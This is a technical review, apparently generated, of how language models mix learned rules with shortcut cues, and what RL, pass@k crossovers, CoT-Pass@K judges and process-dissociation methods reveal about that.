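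*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* introduced a related measure for ordinary mathematics problems. This measure, "pre-memorization train accuracy", is a model's accuracy on training problems before it starts to copy the exact reasoning steps of the training solutions. Across several models and two collections of problems, it closely predicted accuracy on test problems (R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

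The measure can distinguish copying from solving only if a correct solution can be written in several ways. In the synthetic task, each problem has only one correct answer, word for word, so a model that works it out produces the same text as a model that remembers it. A more informative test would be to replace the ten irrelevant tokens in a training problem and see whether the model still solves it.

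### What GRPO changed

Qin and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on the 128 RL problems, sampling eight answers to each at temperature 1. They list 100 passes through these problems, which allows up to 800 attempts at each one. Accuracy rose on both the RL and test problems, but more on the RL problems. The researchers plot the gains as curves but do not give numbers for them in the text.

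Most of the improvement in precision came at temperatures above 0.5. Coverage, measured here with 128 samples per problem, rose only a little. So the task reproduced the three effects from mathematics. Since the researchers designed it to do so, the result shows that a mixture could produce these effects but is weak evidence that one does in Qwen2.5.

The experiment was unusually favourable to the rule in one respect. Because the cue was uniform in the RL data, it almost never agreed with the rule, so following it could rarely earn a reward. RL should therefore have shifted the model towards the rule on any steps where it still followed a mix of the two.

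It is unclear whether the shift from the cue to the rule took place. As on MATH-500, sharpening alone could explain the gains at high temperatures. The researchers call the gain "execution robustness", but they did not count mistakes in actions and mistakes in states separately. An improvement in decoding the problem states would indicate this shift, but in their results it would look the same as an improvement in looking up the states.

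The gap between the RL problems and the test problems suggests that some of what the model learned in RL was specific to those 128 problems. It may have memorised some of the answers, since it had hundreds of attempts at each problem and was rewarded for every success. It may also have learned some of the entries missing from its state table. If the model guesses a missing entry correctly, the reward makes that guess more likely next time, which helps with every other problem that needs the entry. But 128 problems contain only about 960 steps, and a random selection of that size would leave out roughly 9% of the 400 entries, so test problems that need those entries would not benefit.

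The limit on prompt length in RL may have widened the gap. The listed limit is 64 tokens, and a prompt with ten actions is 65 tokens long. If the software dropped these prompts, about 107 of the 128 problems would have remained, enough for three full batches of 32 per pass, or 300 steps in 100 passes. All 128 problems would have given 400 steps, and the researchers report about 300. So the model quite possibly never practised the longest problems in RL, which would have put it at a disadvantage if the test included them.

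### Without the cue, with fewer actions, with more data

The researchers repeated the experiment with three changes, to find out when RL increases coverage.

They first removed the cue tokens from all the data, and RL then increased coverage by more than it had with them. This is their most direct evidence that the cue did some harm. However, removing the cues also shortens the prompt by 5 to 10 cues and puts each problem state right beside the next, which could make the action connecting them easier to learn. Replacing the cues with random tokens in pre-training would have kept the length and spacing the same.

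The result also concerns the gain from RL, while the superposition claim is about the model before RL. The most useful measurement for that claim would be the accuracy a model reaches when pre-trained without cues. If it also levelled off near 40%, the cue would be very unlikely to be the cause of the plateau. If the model solved nearly everything, the researchers' explanation would look much stronger, and the gaps in the state table would matter little.

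Next, they kept the cue but reduced the number of actions. Coverage and accuracy under greedy decoding both increased, and the change mainly affected results at low temperatures. With fewer actions, both tables have fewer entries, and the model sees each one more often. This should improve results whether the cue or missing entries had held the model back, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

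The third change, using four times as many RL problems, greatly increased the gain in coverage, though the model still did not solve every problem. Qin and colleagues contrast this with findings that RL can achieve most of its effect with very little data. They take their result as a sign that RL can get past the coverage wall when the model can try new actions and apply what it learns to similarly structured problems.

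If the model lacked some state-table entries, more data would help for a simpler reason. Four times as many problems (512 instead of 128) contain about 3,800 steps, enough to include nearly all of the 400 entries several times. The model could then have learned the missing entries from reward without becoming any less dependent on the cue. How well this works may depend on pre-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that a model needs some minimal exposure to a context in pre-training before RL reliably extends its skills to that context. If the same holds for single facts, RL should work better for entries that appeared a few times in pre-training than for entries that never appeared.

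The researchers acknowledge that the small number of states also makes coverage much easier to increase here than in mathematics. A model missing one entry will almost certainly guess the right state in at least one of its 128 samples, and GRPO can reinforce that guess. On a competition problem, a model that lacks the necessary idea has no list of 20 candidates to choose from, so it may never produce a correct solution for GRPO to reinforce.

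## Telling a mixture from one imperfect procedure

The 40% score that Qin and colleagues reported could come from a mixture of strategies or from one procedure that makes occasional errors, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

### Three ways to score 40%

Suppose that problems have 5 to 10 steps, as in the synthetic task, and that an answer is correct only if every step is right. The cues are random, so a model that follows one picks the right action 5% of the time. Each of these hypothetical models then scores about 40%:

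- A *whole-answer mixture* applies the rule perfectly in 40% of its answers and follows the cues throughout the rest.
- A *single-step mixture* chooses afresh at each step. It applies the rule perfectly on 87.6% of steps and follows the cue on the others, so it is right on 0.876 + 0.124 × 0.05 = 88.2% of steps.
- An *imperfect procedure* ignores the cues. It always tries to apply the rule, slips at random, and is right on 88.2% of steps.

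The whole-answer mixture scores 40% because random cues almost never lead to a complete correct answer. The other two models complete a problem of *n* steps with probability 0.882ⁿ, which averages out over the six lengths at

(0.882⁵ + 0.882⁶ + … + 0.882¹⁰) / 6 ≈ 40%

Breaking the score down by problem length helps a little, because the whole-answer mixture scores 40% at every length, while the other two models fall from 53% at five steps to 28% at ten. A set of 512 test problems, the number Qin and colleagues used, contains about 85 of each length, which is enough to detect a drop of that size.

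A gentler decline in accuracy with length is harder to interpret. Suppose a whole-answer mixture uses the rule in 60% of its answers and gets 94.7% of steps right when it does. Its accuracy also averages 40%, falling from 46% at five steps to 35% at ten. Comparing accuracy across lengths cannot distinguish the single-step mixture from the imperfect procedure, since both get 88.2% of steps right.

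### Agreement and conflict items

To tell a mixture from one imperfect procedure, an experimenter has to control the cues. The table shows what happens when every cue in a problem points to the right action (an agreement item) and when every cue points to a wrong one (a conflict item).

| | 5 steps, random cues | 10 steps, random cues | 10 steps, agreement | 10 steps, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
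| Whole-answer mixture | 40% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Single-step mixture | 53% | 28% | 100% | 27% |
| Imperfect procedure | 53% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

Both mixtures solve every agreement item, while the imperfect procedure gains nothing from helpful cues.

The same comparison can measure how heavily a model relies on the shortcut. Let *w* be the share of answers that come from the rule and *a* the accuracy of those answers. If the shortcut is always right on agreement items and always wrong on conflict items, then

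agreement accuracy = wa + (1 − w)

conflict accuracy = wa

The gap between accuracy on agreement items and accuracy on conflict items is 1 − *w*, the share of answers that come from the shortcut. Dividing the conflict accuracy by *w* then gives *a*, the rule's accuracy. If a model gets 88% of agreement items and 48% of conflict items right, the gap is 40 points, so *w* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, this model scores 68%. A model with no shortcut, whose rule works 68% of the time, gets the same total but shows no gap.

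Small tests give only rough estimates. With 100 items of each kind, the 95% margin of error on this gap is about 12 points, so *w* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.72. With 1,000 of each, the margin is just under 4 points.

The wrong answers also help distinguish a mixture from a single imperfect procedure. On conflict items, the mixture in this example should give the cue's answer 40% of the time and some other wrong answer 12% of the time. A single procedure that made random errors would seldom give the cue's answer.

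### Process dissociation

Psychologists have used this subtraction since 1991, when Larry Jacoby introduced it as the *process dissociation procedure* to separate deliberate recollection from a feeling of familiarity. His participants read some words or solved them as anagrams, then heard a different list. In one test they had to call a word "old" if it came from either list, and in another only if they had heard it. A feeling of familiarity with a word from the first list leads participants to answer "old", which is right in the first test and wrong in the second.

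Jacoby assumed that people recollect such a word with probability *R* and otherwise rely on familiarity, which leads them to call it old with probability *F*. They therefore call it old with probability R + (1 − R)F in the first test and (1 − R)F in the second, and subtracting the second from the first gives *R*. Lindsay and Jacoby (1994) applied the idea to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red". If reading the word is the shortcut and naming the colour is the rule, their equations are the same as those for *w* and *a*.

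The procedure drew heavy criticism. Curran and Hintzman (1995) objected that recollection and familiarity are not independent, which biases the estimate of familiarity. Ratcliff, Van Zandt and McKoon (1995) showed that a single-process memory model can produce data that the procedure attributes to two processes. The equations always return two numbers, so they can't by themselves establish that two processes exist.

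For language models, the objection about independence affects *a* more than *w*. Suppose a model uses the rule on the easiest 60% of problems and gets 80% of those right, but would get only 30% of the rest right if it used the rule on them. The equations correctly give *w* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.8. But if training removed the shortcut and changed nothing else, the model would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% rather than 80%.

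A more damaging problem is that the conflict items may be harder in themselves, as reversed wordings like the one in the olive-oil problem may be. A pupil who ignores keywords might still get 88% of the straightforward problems and 48% of the reversed ones right, and the equations would then give the wrong result that 40% of her answers came from a shortcut. The synthetic task avoids this problem because its cues are separate tokens.

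### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen brought the comparison to language models in 2019 with a test set called HANS. It tests natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the standard training data, the first sentence usually implied the second if it contained all of the second's words, so a model could do well by looking for shared words. HANS includes pairs for which this shortcut works as well as pairs for which it fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

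The models they tested included BERT, then one of the strongest available. These models got nearly all the agreement pairs right but, in most cases, fewer than 10% of the conflict pairs. By the equations, *w* is below about 0.1, even though the models did well on ordinary test data.

However, in HANS the second sentence follows from the first in every agreement pair and in no conflict pair. A model that tended to answer "yes" to sentences of this kind, for whatever reason, would therefore also do better on the agreement pairs. A test can avoid this problem by including items on which the cue wrongly suggests "no".

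### When the cue only nudges the answer

The equations assume that each answer comes entirely from the rule or entirely from the shortcut. If a network blends the two within an answer, the equations still give a value for *w*, but that value no longer measures how often the network uses each one.

Take a problem with two possible answers. Working it out gives the right answer a lead of 0.96 in the network's scores, and the cue adds 1.04 to whichever answer it favours. With only two answers, the earlier formula for sampling at temperature *T* reduces to

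p = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead / T))

At temperature 1, the lead is 2.00 on agreement items and −0.08 on conflict items, which gives accuracies of 88% and 48%. These match the accuracies of the mixture with w = 0.6, but here both influences contribute to every answer.

The apparent weight also changes with conditions unrelated to the cue. At temperature 0.5, the same network gets 98% and 46%, so *w* seems to fall to 0.48. On easier problems, where working out the answer gives a lead of 4, the accuracies at temperature 1 are 99% and 95%. The gap is about 4 points, so *w* seems to rise to 0.96.

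Making the rule easier to apply may therefore help distinguish a blend from a switch. If a model uses the shortcut for a fixed 40% of its answers, this change will raise *a* but leave the gap at 40 points, whereas in a blend the gap will shrink. The test isn't conclusive, because the gap could also shrink if a model that switches uses the shortcut less often on easier problems.

### What repeated sampling adds

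Sampling many answers to the same problem shows how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose the hypothetical models from the start of the section each answer one ten-step conflict item many times. In 60% of samples, the whole-answer mixture gives the wrong answer that the cues lead to, so a majority vote would choose it. The imperfect procedure is right in only 28% of samples, but it can make different errors at any step, so its wrong answers vary and the correct one wins the vote. The correct answer would also win with the single-step mixture, but that model's wrong actions would match the cues.

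Coverage hides all of this. With 64 samples, each of these models is practically certain to solve the problem at least once.

Lucky guesses can also raise coverage, even when there are many possible answers. In the formula that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the success rate *p* can come from sound reasoning or from luck. Answers in AIME, the American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

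1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

A model that could narrow the answer down to 100 plausible numbers, without being able to solve the problem, would have a 92% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a *k* between 2 and 32 for this reason. That limits lucky guesses, but the test then misses sound solutions that the model finds only once in several hundred attempts.

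*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) considers a model that knows the answers to a fraction *K* of multiple-choice questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If the chance of guessing correctly is *c*, the model's accuracy is K + (1 − K)c. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, *K* is 60%, and one in seven correct answers is a lucky guess. A signal computed from the model's own output, such as how often its samples agree, cannot distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

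### Does the base model already have the solutions?

Lucky guesses are central to a dispute about what RL does for mathematical reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that RL makes existing solutions more likely and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

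One of their experiments followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training. These are its results on 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the model's score rose 3 points with one attempt per problem but fell more than 4 points with 256. A base model of the same size solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

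With so many samples, some of the base model's successes on AIME could be lucky. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without written reasoning, the base model had sound solutions to 5 of 6 and the RL-trained model to 4 of 6. These samples are too small to tell which model is better, but at least some of the base model's rare successes were not luck.

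Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers in programming. This is stronger evidence against the guessing explanation, because a program has to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible by chance.

Judging a written solution is less clear-cut than these counts make it look. The researchers print one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The task is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's final method is valid, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. It then subtracts one total from the other, so the two errors cancel and the answer, 73, is correct. A marker would accept this solution if judging the method but reject it if checking every line.

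### Requiring correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that the crossovers came largely from such flawed solutions. It proposed *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a sample as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. CoT-Pass@K is otherwise calculated like pass@k.

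There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it. In ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. In CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *K* up to 1,024.

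In one of their examples, the task is to find the greatest number that is smaller than the square of one diagonal for every rhombus with its corners on a given hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would have led to 960 if the rest of the work had been correct. But it also put a corner in the wrong place and arrived at 480, the right answer. Ordinary pass@k counts this solution as a success, though it clearly should not count as evidence that the model can solve the problem.

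Wen and colleagues saw a smaller advantage on MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier competition, where the base model soon found solutions that the judge accepted. They saw no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. They suggest that the first two were too easy or already familiar to the base model, and that Minerva differed too much from the RL training data. These explanations are reasonable, but the main result still rests on 60 AIME problems and one pair of models.

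Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that GRPO favours sound reasoning. Let α be the chance of a correct final answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and *p* the share of samples with sound reasoning. For large groups, the average advantage of a sample with sound reasoning is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. But on an agreement item, a shortcut that is always right beats a rule that is right 80% of the time, so the sign reverses and GRPO favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way. In their own training run, after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, yet the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of the solutions.

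### Can a judge recognise a lucky answer?

CoT-Pass@K depends on the accuracy of its judge, and accepting flawed solutions affects it differently from rejecting sound ones. If the judge accepts some flawed solutions, lucky answers can again raise the score at large *K*. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem ten times, always by luck, and the judge has an independent 30% chance of accepting each solution. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

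Lenient judging cannot easily explain the result that Wen and colleagues reported, because it would have pulled both models' scores up towards their ordinary pass@k, where the base model had caught up. Unfair rejections are a greater threat to the result. The judge was instructed to look for missing steps, so it may have rejected sound solutions that the base model wrote down too briefly. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by checking some of the difficult cases by hand.

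Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judging directly. They made altered copies of 720 correct solutions written by two newer Qwen models. In one set, they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning but left the final answer alone. Three judges, including the one used by Wen and colleagues, accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones.

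The two larger judges often rejected a solution when the researchers changed only its final answer. They accepted the wrong answer more often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the reasoning. So these judges mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted most of the wrong answers too.

This is a serious problem for CoT-Pass@K, though the audit doesn't show that the judges miss every kind of flaw. A judge may dismiss one changed number in a long solution as a minor slip but still object to treating a rhombus as a square. The judges did reject many solutions by older models, for which CoT-Pass@K was on average 19.7 points below pass@k. For newer models the difference was only 4.1 points. Newer models may guess less, but the difference would also be small if the judges were checking whether the reasoning and answer agree, because they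 usually do when the answer is correct.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes a more modest safeguard of checking a random sample of the successful solutions and reporting the share that are invalid. Qu also recommends testing a problem's component skills separately. A model that solves whole problems but fails on the skills they seem to require may be using a shortcut, a memorised answer, or a valid method that the researcher did not think of.

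### Are the crossovers real?

Yue and colleagues and their critics both assumed that base models overtake RL-trained ones. Yang (2026) tested that assumption in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same samples, so a chance difference can persist along a stretch of the curve and look like a trend. Yang accepted a crossover only if the RL-trained model was reliably ahead at some smaller *k* and reliably behind at some larger one, using a margin of error that covered the whole curve at once.

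Only one of nine public RL-trained models passed this test, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of models tested. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used. The limit on answer length also affected the results, because unfinished answers count as wrong. At about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and its RL-trained version in 12.2%. On the same 1,000 problems, that pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unreliable one at 16,000 and a reliable one at 32,000.

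Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. Two models with 1.5 billion weights showed reliable crossovers, falling behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 samples. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with four versions of GRPO and drew up to 4,096 samples for each of 3,000 problems. All four trained models fell behind the base model at about 200 samples and stayed behind, while one trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Qin and colleagues used only 64 samples on MATH-500, so they could have missed a loss of this kind.

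The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model had solved. After RL, the model gave the same wrong answer to these problems again and again. On other problems that had been just as hard, its success rate rose several times over. For example, the base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RL, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that this happens because RL can commit the model to a wrong kind of answer before it has sampled the rare correct one.

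This pattern could arise if a shortcut had displaced genuine problem-solving on those problems, but a flawed procedure could also produce a consistent wrong answer. The base model had solved many of the collapsed problems only once in 128 or 256 attempts. If that single success was a lucky guess, RL narrowed the model's various wrong answers to one without destroying any ability. Yang found that giving the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's successful reasoning usually failed to lead it to the correct answer. That could mean that the trained model had become strongly biased toward the wrong answer, or that the base model's reasoning had never been sound.

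Even where the crossovers are real, they don't establish that a base model sets a fixed limit on what RL can teach. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. They report that RL can teach behaviour the base model almost never produces if the reward also gives credit for partial progress. For mathematics, they tested this on a single AIME problem, with partial credit for five parts of a known solution.

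## Why training can keep both the rule and the shortcut

It is puzzling that a model would keep using a cue alongside a learned rule that already determines the answer, since the cue adds no information. In the synthetic task that Qin and colleagues built, two successive problem states identify the action, whatever cue stands between them. Pre-training penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. A model that applied the rule with complete confidence would have *p* = 1 and a penalty of zero, which using the cue could not reduce.

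Qin and colleagues inferred that training kept both the rule and the shortcut in their models, but they did not test why. Simpler experiments suggest several explanations. A network may learn the shortcut first, after which learning the rule reduces the training loss by less. It may apply the rule with too little confidence, especially on rare inputs. Or training may stop before the rule has replaced the shortcut.

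### The cue's head start

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one of their main examples, the correct label is the product of ten particular entries, so it depends on whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd. The cue, which is the product of four other entries, agrees with the label in a share λ of the training examples, here 90%.

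The cue has a large advantage at the start because it is simpler. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight changes the loss. Qiu and colleagues calculate that for strings of *n* entries, the initial gradient for a product of *k* entries shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−2)/2). The gradient for the four-entry cue is therefore larger than the one for the ten-entry rule by a factor that grows as *n*³. The cue's gradient is also proportional to λ − ½, so a cue's strength depends on how closely it follows the label as well as on how simple it is.

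Learning the cue then weakens the signal for the rule. Suppose the network has learned to give the cue's answer with 90% confidence and knows nothing else. It is off by 0.1 on the 90% of examples where the cue is right, and by 0.9 on the other 10%. The gradient for the rule is proportional to the average error:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A network that had learned nothing would be off by 0.5 on every example, so the signal has fallen to 36% of its original strength. In general, the fraction that remains is 4λ(1−λ), so if the cue agrees with the label 99% of the time, only about 4% of the signal is left.

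This explains why a network learns the rule late, but not why it would keep the cue. Given unlimited fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the rule perfectly even when the cue agreed with 99% of the labels. Networks don't always learn the cue first, either. Qiu and colleagues also tested features that a network can learn in stages, with each stage making the next easier, and the networks learned the rule and the cue at the same time.

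### When the rule is right but not certain

The puzzle assumes that the network applies the rule with complete confidence, and real networks never do. Let the rule add a score *r* to the right answer, and let the cue add a score *c* to the answer it favours. With two possible answers, the average loss that Qiu and colleagues analyse is

loss = −λ log φ(r + c) − (1 − λ) log φ(r − c)

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. For any *r*, one can work out which *c* makes the loss smallest. These are the values for λ = 0.9, with the accuracies that follow at temperature 1:

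| Rule's score | Best cue score | Accuracy on agreement items | Accuracy on conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 93% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 96% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 99.8% | 98% |

Under Qiu and colleagues' loss function, the best cue score starts at log(λ/(1−λ)) and falls to half of that, or 1.10 in this example, as the rule's score grows without limit. They state that the best cue score goes to zero, but only the benefit of using the cue does. When the rule's score is 5, the cue lowers the average loss from 0.0067 to 0.0040, so training still favours it, but only slightly.

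A network can therefore keep using a cue long after it has learned the rule, because the cue easily adds a little confidence on most examples. Once the rule is strong, though, the failure rate is far below 40%, because under greedy decoding the cue overrides the rule only while the rule's score is below about 1.4. A mixture that often gives wrong answers also needs a weak rule, which can result from stopping training early.

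Rare inputs are another reason the shortcut can survive training. A network might apply the rule with a score of 5 to familiar inputs but only 1 to unusual ones, so the cue would decide many of the unusual ones. Rare inputs can't explain all the failures in Qin and colleagues' synthetic task, though, because a cue that suggests an action can't supply a missing entry in the state table.

### A mixture fitted to a model's predictions

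Park, who co-authored that study, had earlier worked on a task that lets researchers measure a mixture directly. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from *Markov chains*, which move between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The researchers fixed a set of between 4 and 2,048 chains and generated each training sequence from one of them, without labeling which one.

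A model can predict the next state by *inference*, using only the sequence so far, or by *retrieval*, comparing the sequence with chains it has memorised. Either method can use the frequencies of single states (unigrams) or of pairs of successive states (bigrams), which makes four algorithms.

Suppose that a sequence is 400 states long and has just reached state 3. State 7 makes up 40 of the 400, and it followed state 3 on 8 of the 20 earlier occasions. The model has memorised two chains, A and B, in which state 3 leads to state 7 with probabilities of 50% and 5%. The algorithms then give these probabilities for state 7 (the numbers are invented):

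| Algorithm | Calculation | Probability of state 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Share of the sequence: 40/400 | 10% |
| Bigram inference | Share of moves from state 3, counting each possible move once extra: (8 + 1)/(20 + 10) | 30% |
| Unigram retrieval | Single states suggest chain A with 80% probability: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% | 41% |
| Bigram retrieval | Pairs suggest chain A with 98% probability: 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 5% | 49% |

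Park and colleagues assumed that the trained model's probabilities were a weighted average of these four predictions. They chose the weights *w* that minimised the average of

(p_model − Σ wₐpₐ)²

with no negative weights and a total of one. A single prediction isn't enough to determine the weights. If the model gives state 7 a probability of 39.5%, equal weights on the two bigram algorithms would explain it, but so would 95% unigram retrieval and 5% unigram inference. The researchers therefore fitted the weights to 300 independent chains at once.

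The fit was close, with squared errors of around 0.001. When the researchers added four arbitrary algorithms to the list, these received almost no weight, so the method does not simply spread weight across every algorithm on the list. The largest errors, about 0.005, were still small. They occurred where the model was moving from one algorithm to another, so the weighted average is least exact for the most mixed models.

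With 64 training chains, most of the weight moved from unigram inference to bigram inference early in training. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly shifted to bigram retrieval, because retrieval predicts the training chains better. The model's loss on those chains fell smoothly throughout, but its predictions for new chains improved sharply and then got worse. Weights fitted only to the training chains predicted both the improvement and the decline. But the model always did slightly better on new chains than these weights predicted, which suggests that its mixture varied somewhat with the sequence.

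With four chains, the model settled on bigram retrieval, but with 2,048, bigram retrieval did not noticeably appear in roughly 108,000 training steps. A model with four times the embedding width, and so more room to memorise, needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared.

This is good evidence that one network can combine several algorithms, but it concerns memorisation, not misleading cues. Retrieval is more like recalling the answer to a familiar exam question than going by a keyword. More training also strengthens the memorising algorithm, because it predicts the training chains better, whereas in the cue experiments of Qiu and colleagues the rule predicts better, so more training should strengthen the rule.

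### Fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offered a general account of when one strategy replaces another. They used three tasks, in which small transformers predicted draws from urns, fitted straight-line relationships or classified items. In each, a model could rely on the particular examples of the task it had seen in training, or use a general method that also worked on new ones. They treated training as a weighing of evidence between the two. After *N* training steps, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

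η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − P

Here ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and *P* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

Early in training *N* is small, so the penalty dominates and the model generalises. The first term grows with training and eventually outweighs the penalty. The researchers fitted only three numbers per setting (α, γ and an exponent inside *P*), and the resulting weights correlated at 0.98 or more with how close the trained models were to each strategy. The fit is impressive, but two strategies were enough to describe the models in all three tasks, and a real language model probably has many more.

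Wurgaft and colleagues studied memorisation and did not test cues. Their formula suggests what might happen with cues if the roles are reversed, with the shortcut as the simple strategy and the rule as the complex one that fits better. The model would start with the shortcut and move to the rule, so the mixture would be temporary. For example, with α = 0.5 and a penalty of 10, the weight on the rule would rise from 10% to 90% as training increased about 2.4-fold. If the rule's advantage in fit were half as large, the change would come four times as late. A model would still be a mixture if its training ended during the change, or later but before the shortcut's small remaining weight had disappeared.

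But the formula treats the rule and the shortcut as alternatives. It leaves out the combination that had the lowest loss in the calculation above, the rule plus a small contribution from the cue. A permanent mixture of this kind would still be consistent with the formula's fit to the memorisation experiments.

### Rule and cue inside one network

Fitted weights describe a model's output, so they can't show whether a strategy that has lost its weight still exists inside the model. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the memorised chains from individual neurons when retrieval dominated, but they left open whether the mechanism for bigram inference was still there. Researchers studying cues have gone further and looked for features of both the rule and the cue in the same network.

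In the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained, the two features mostly used different neurons. Some neurons had their largest weights on the four entries of the cue and kept them there, while others gradually developed large weights on the ten entries of the rule. The cue neurons kept their influence long after the network had learned the rule when the cue agreed with 90% of labels, but their weights shrank over time when it agreed with only about 60%.

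Earlier work on images found that a network can learn the features needed to apply the rule and still rely on the cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background matched the bird in 95% of training images. The network's accuracy was 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background, but when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy was 93.7% on the worse of the two kinds of bird. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 94% on the grey images and 38.4% on the worst combination. These networks were pretrained on a large collection of other photographs, so they may have already learned features useful for recognizing birds, but the researchers got similar results on other data without pretraining.

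They then kept the network fixed and retrained only its last layer, which turns features into an answer, on a small set of images where the background was uninformative. This greatly improved accuracy on the mismatched images. Qiu and colleagues traced such improvements to a drop in the last-layer weights on the cue's neurons relative to the weights on the rule's neurons. However, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that retrained networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

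Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The Markov-chain model instead averages probabilities. Suppose the rule alone would give the right answer a probability of 99% and the cue alone would give it 10%. An equal average is 54.5%, but adding the scores gives about 92%. A confident rule can outweigh the cue when scores are added, whereas averaging gives the cue the same weight however confident the rule becomes.

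There is less evidence from language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. In one version of the training data, most negative sentences were in capitals and most positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2".

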